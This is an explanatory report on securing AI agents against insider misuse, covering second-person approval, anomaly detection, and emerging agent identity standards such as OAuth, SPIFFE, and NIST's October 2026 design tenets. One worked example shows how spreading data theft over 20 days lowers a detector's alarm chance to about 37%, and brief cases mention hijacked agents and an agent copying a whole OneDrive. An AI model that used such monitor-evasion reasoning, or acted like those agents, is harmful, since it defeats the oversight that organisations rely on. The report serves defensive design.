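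The rule that both Carol and Dana must sign a new account number is an example of separation of duties, in which no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Nobody can approve every file a colleague opens, but the company could require a second person for exports of more than 50 customer records. Software has to enforce this, since someone at xAI bypassed the review process for Grok's prompt. The second approver must also be a person, because otherwise Carol could have her own agent approve her request. Kevin Surace of TokenCore told Global Security Mag that approval from another agent isn't acceptable, and he wants a fingerprint on a trusted device.

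A careless approver is probably a greater danger to this control than a dishonest one. Suppose one colleague in 1,000 would knowingly help Carol, while one in five approves requests without reading them. She would then be 200 times as likely to get past the control through carelessness as through collusion. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a thief sends so many sign-in prompts that the victim eventually accepts one.

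Anomaly detection compares behaviour with a record of what is normal. Guidance from SANS and AWS recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning the rules, since software built to monitor people will misread agents. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are already running during that month. If Carol is using one to steal then, her theft becomes part of the record of normal behaviour.

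Such a detector is more likely to catch a large theft in one day than the same theft spread over several weeks. Suppose each of 1,000 employees opens an average of 40 records a day, with a standard deviation of 10 and a normal distribution, and the software raises an alarm above 70. If Carol takes 200 extra records in one day, it will almost certainly catch her. If she takes ten extra records a day for 20 working days, the chance of an alarm is only about 37%. Over those 20 days, her honest colleagues will cause about 27 false alarms. Real work is less regular, so a real detector would probably raise more.

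The available evidence fits this pattern. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 partly because it made thousands of rapid requests, and the employee's agent that copied a whole OneDrive drew attention because of the volume. But Abbasi and colleagues' detector of hijacked agents raised far more false alerts than true ones. None of these cases measures how much monitoring reduces insider theft. The SANS and AWS recommendations, as Help Net Security reports them, don't include detection rates, and Emily's example is hypothetical. These controls are sensible on general grounds, but the percentage of thieves they would catch is unknown.

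### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Many of these controls require software to know which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. If every vendor answers these questions in its own way, the controls stop working when an agent moves from one company's system to another's. NIST's August post describes several standards that could help.

| Standard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets Alice give an agent limited access without giving it her password |
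| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own identity, which other software can verify |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Narrow a grant to a particular action on a particular item |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a key, so that a thief can't use a copied token alone |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at each handover |
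| AuthZEN | Gives applications a common way to ask a separate policy service for a decision |

OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE are established, while WIMSE and Transaction Tokens are still being developed. NIST considers the existing standards good enough for companies to start using short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials now. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Companies may therefore have a suitable standard but no working system that uses it.

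Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts this kind of project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the February paper drew about 650 responses. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and more favoured adapting them.

NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and that stopping a confused deputy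 requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions. It acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with tested examples is still to come.

Governments have a similar gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well existing public systems can handle agents. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority was still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on this and scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November.

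Many other bodies are working on parts of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than one might expect between the W3C and the IETF, two of the main groups that write web and internet standards. Both groups still have to settle what an agent's identity refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the joint OAuth and WIMSE session at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed the difference between a program and one running copy of it. If Alice's assistant creates a subagent to book a room, the hotel might need to know which product it is, which copy is running, or only that it has permission to book.

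Flanagan also warns that identifying agents could expose the people who use them. An airline that sees someone's search learns where they might fly, but an agent's full instructions could also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, different services could link these details. But a service can often verify that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. Alice's company could keep her name in its own log for investigations and send the hotel only proof that the assistant may book the room.
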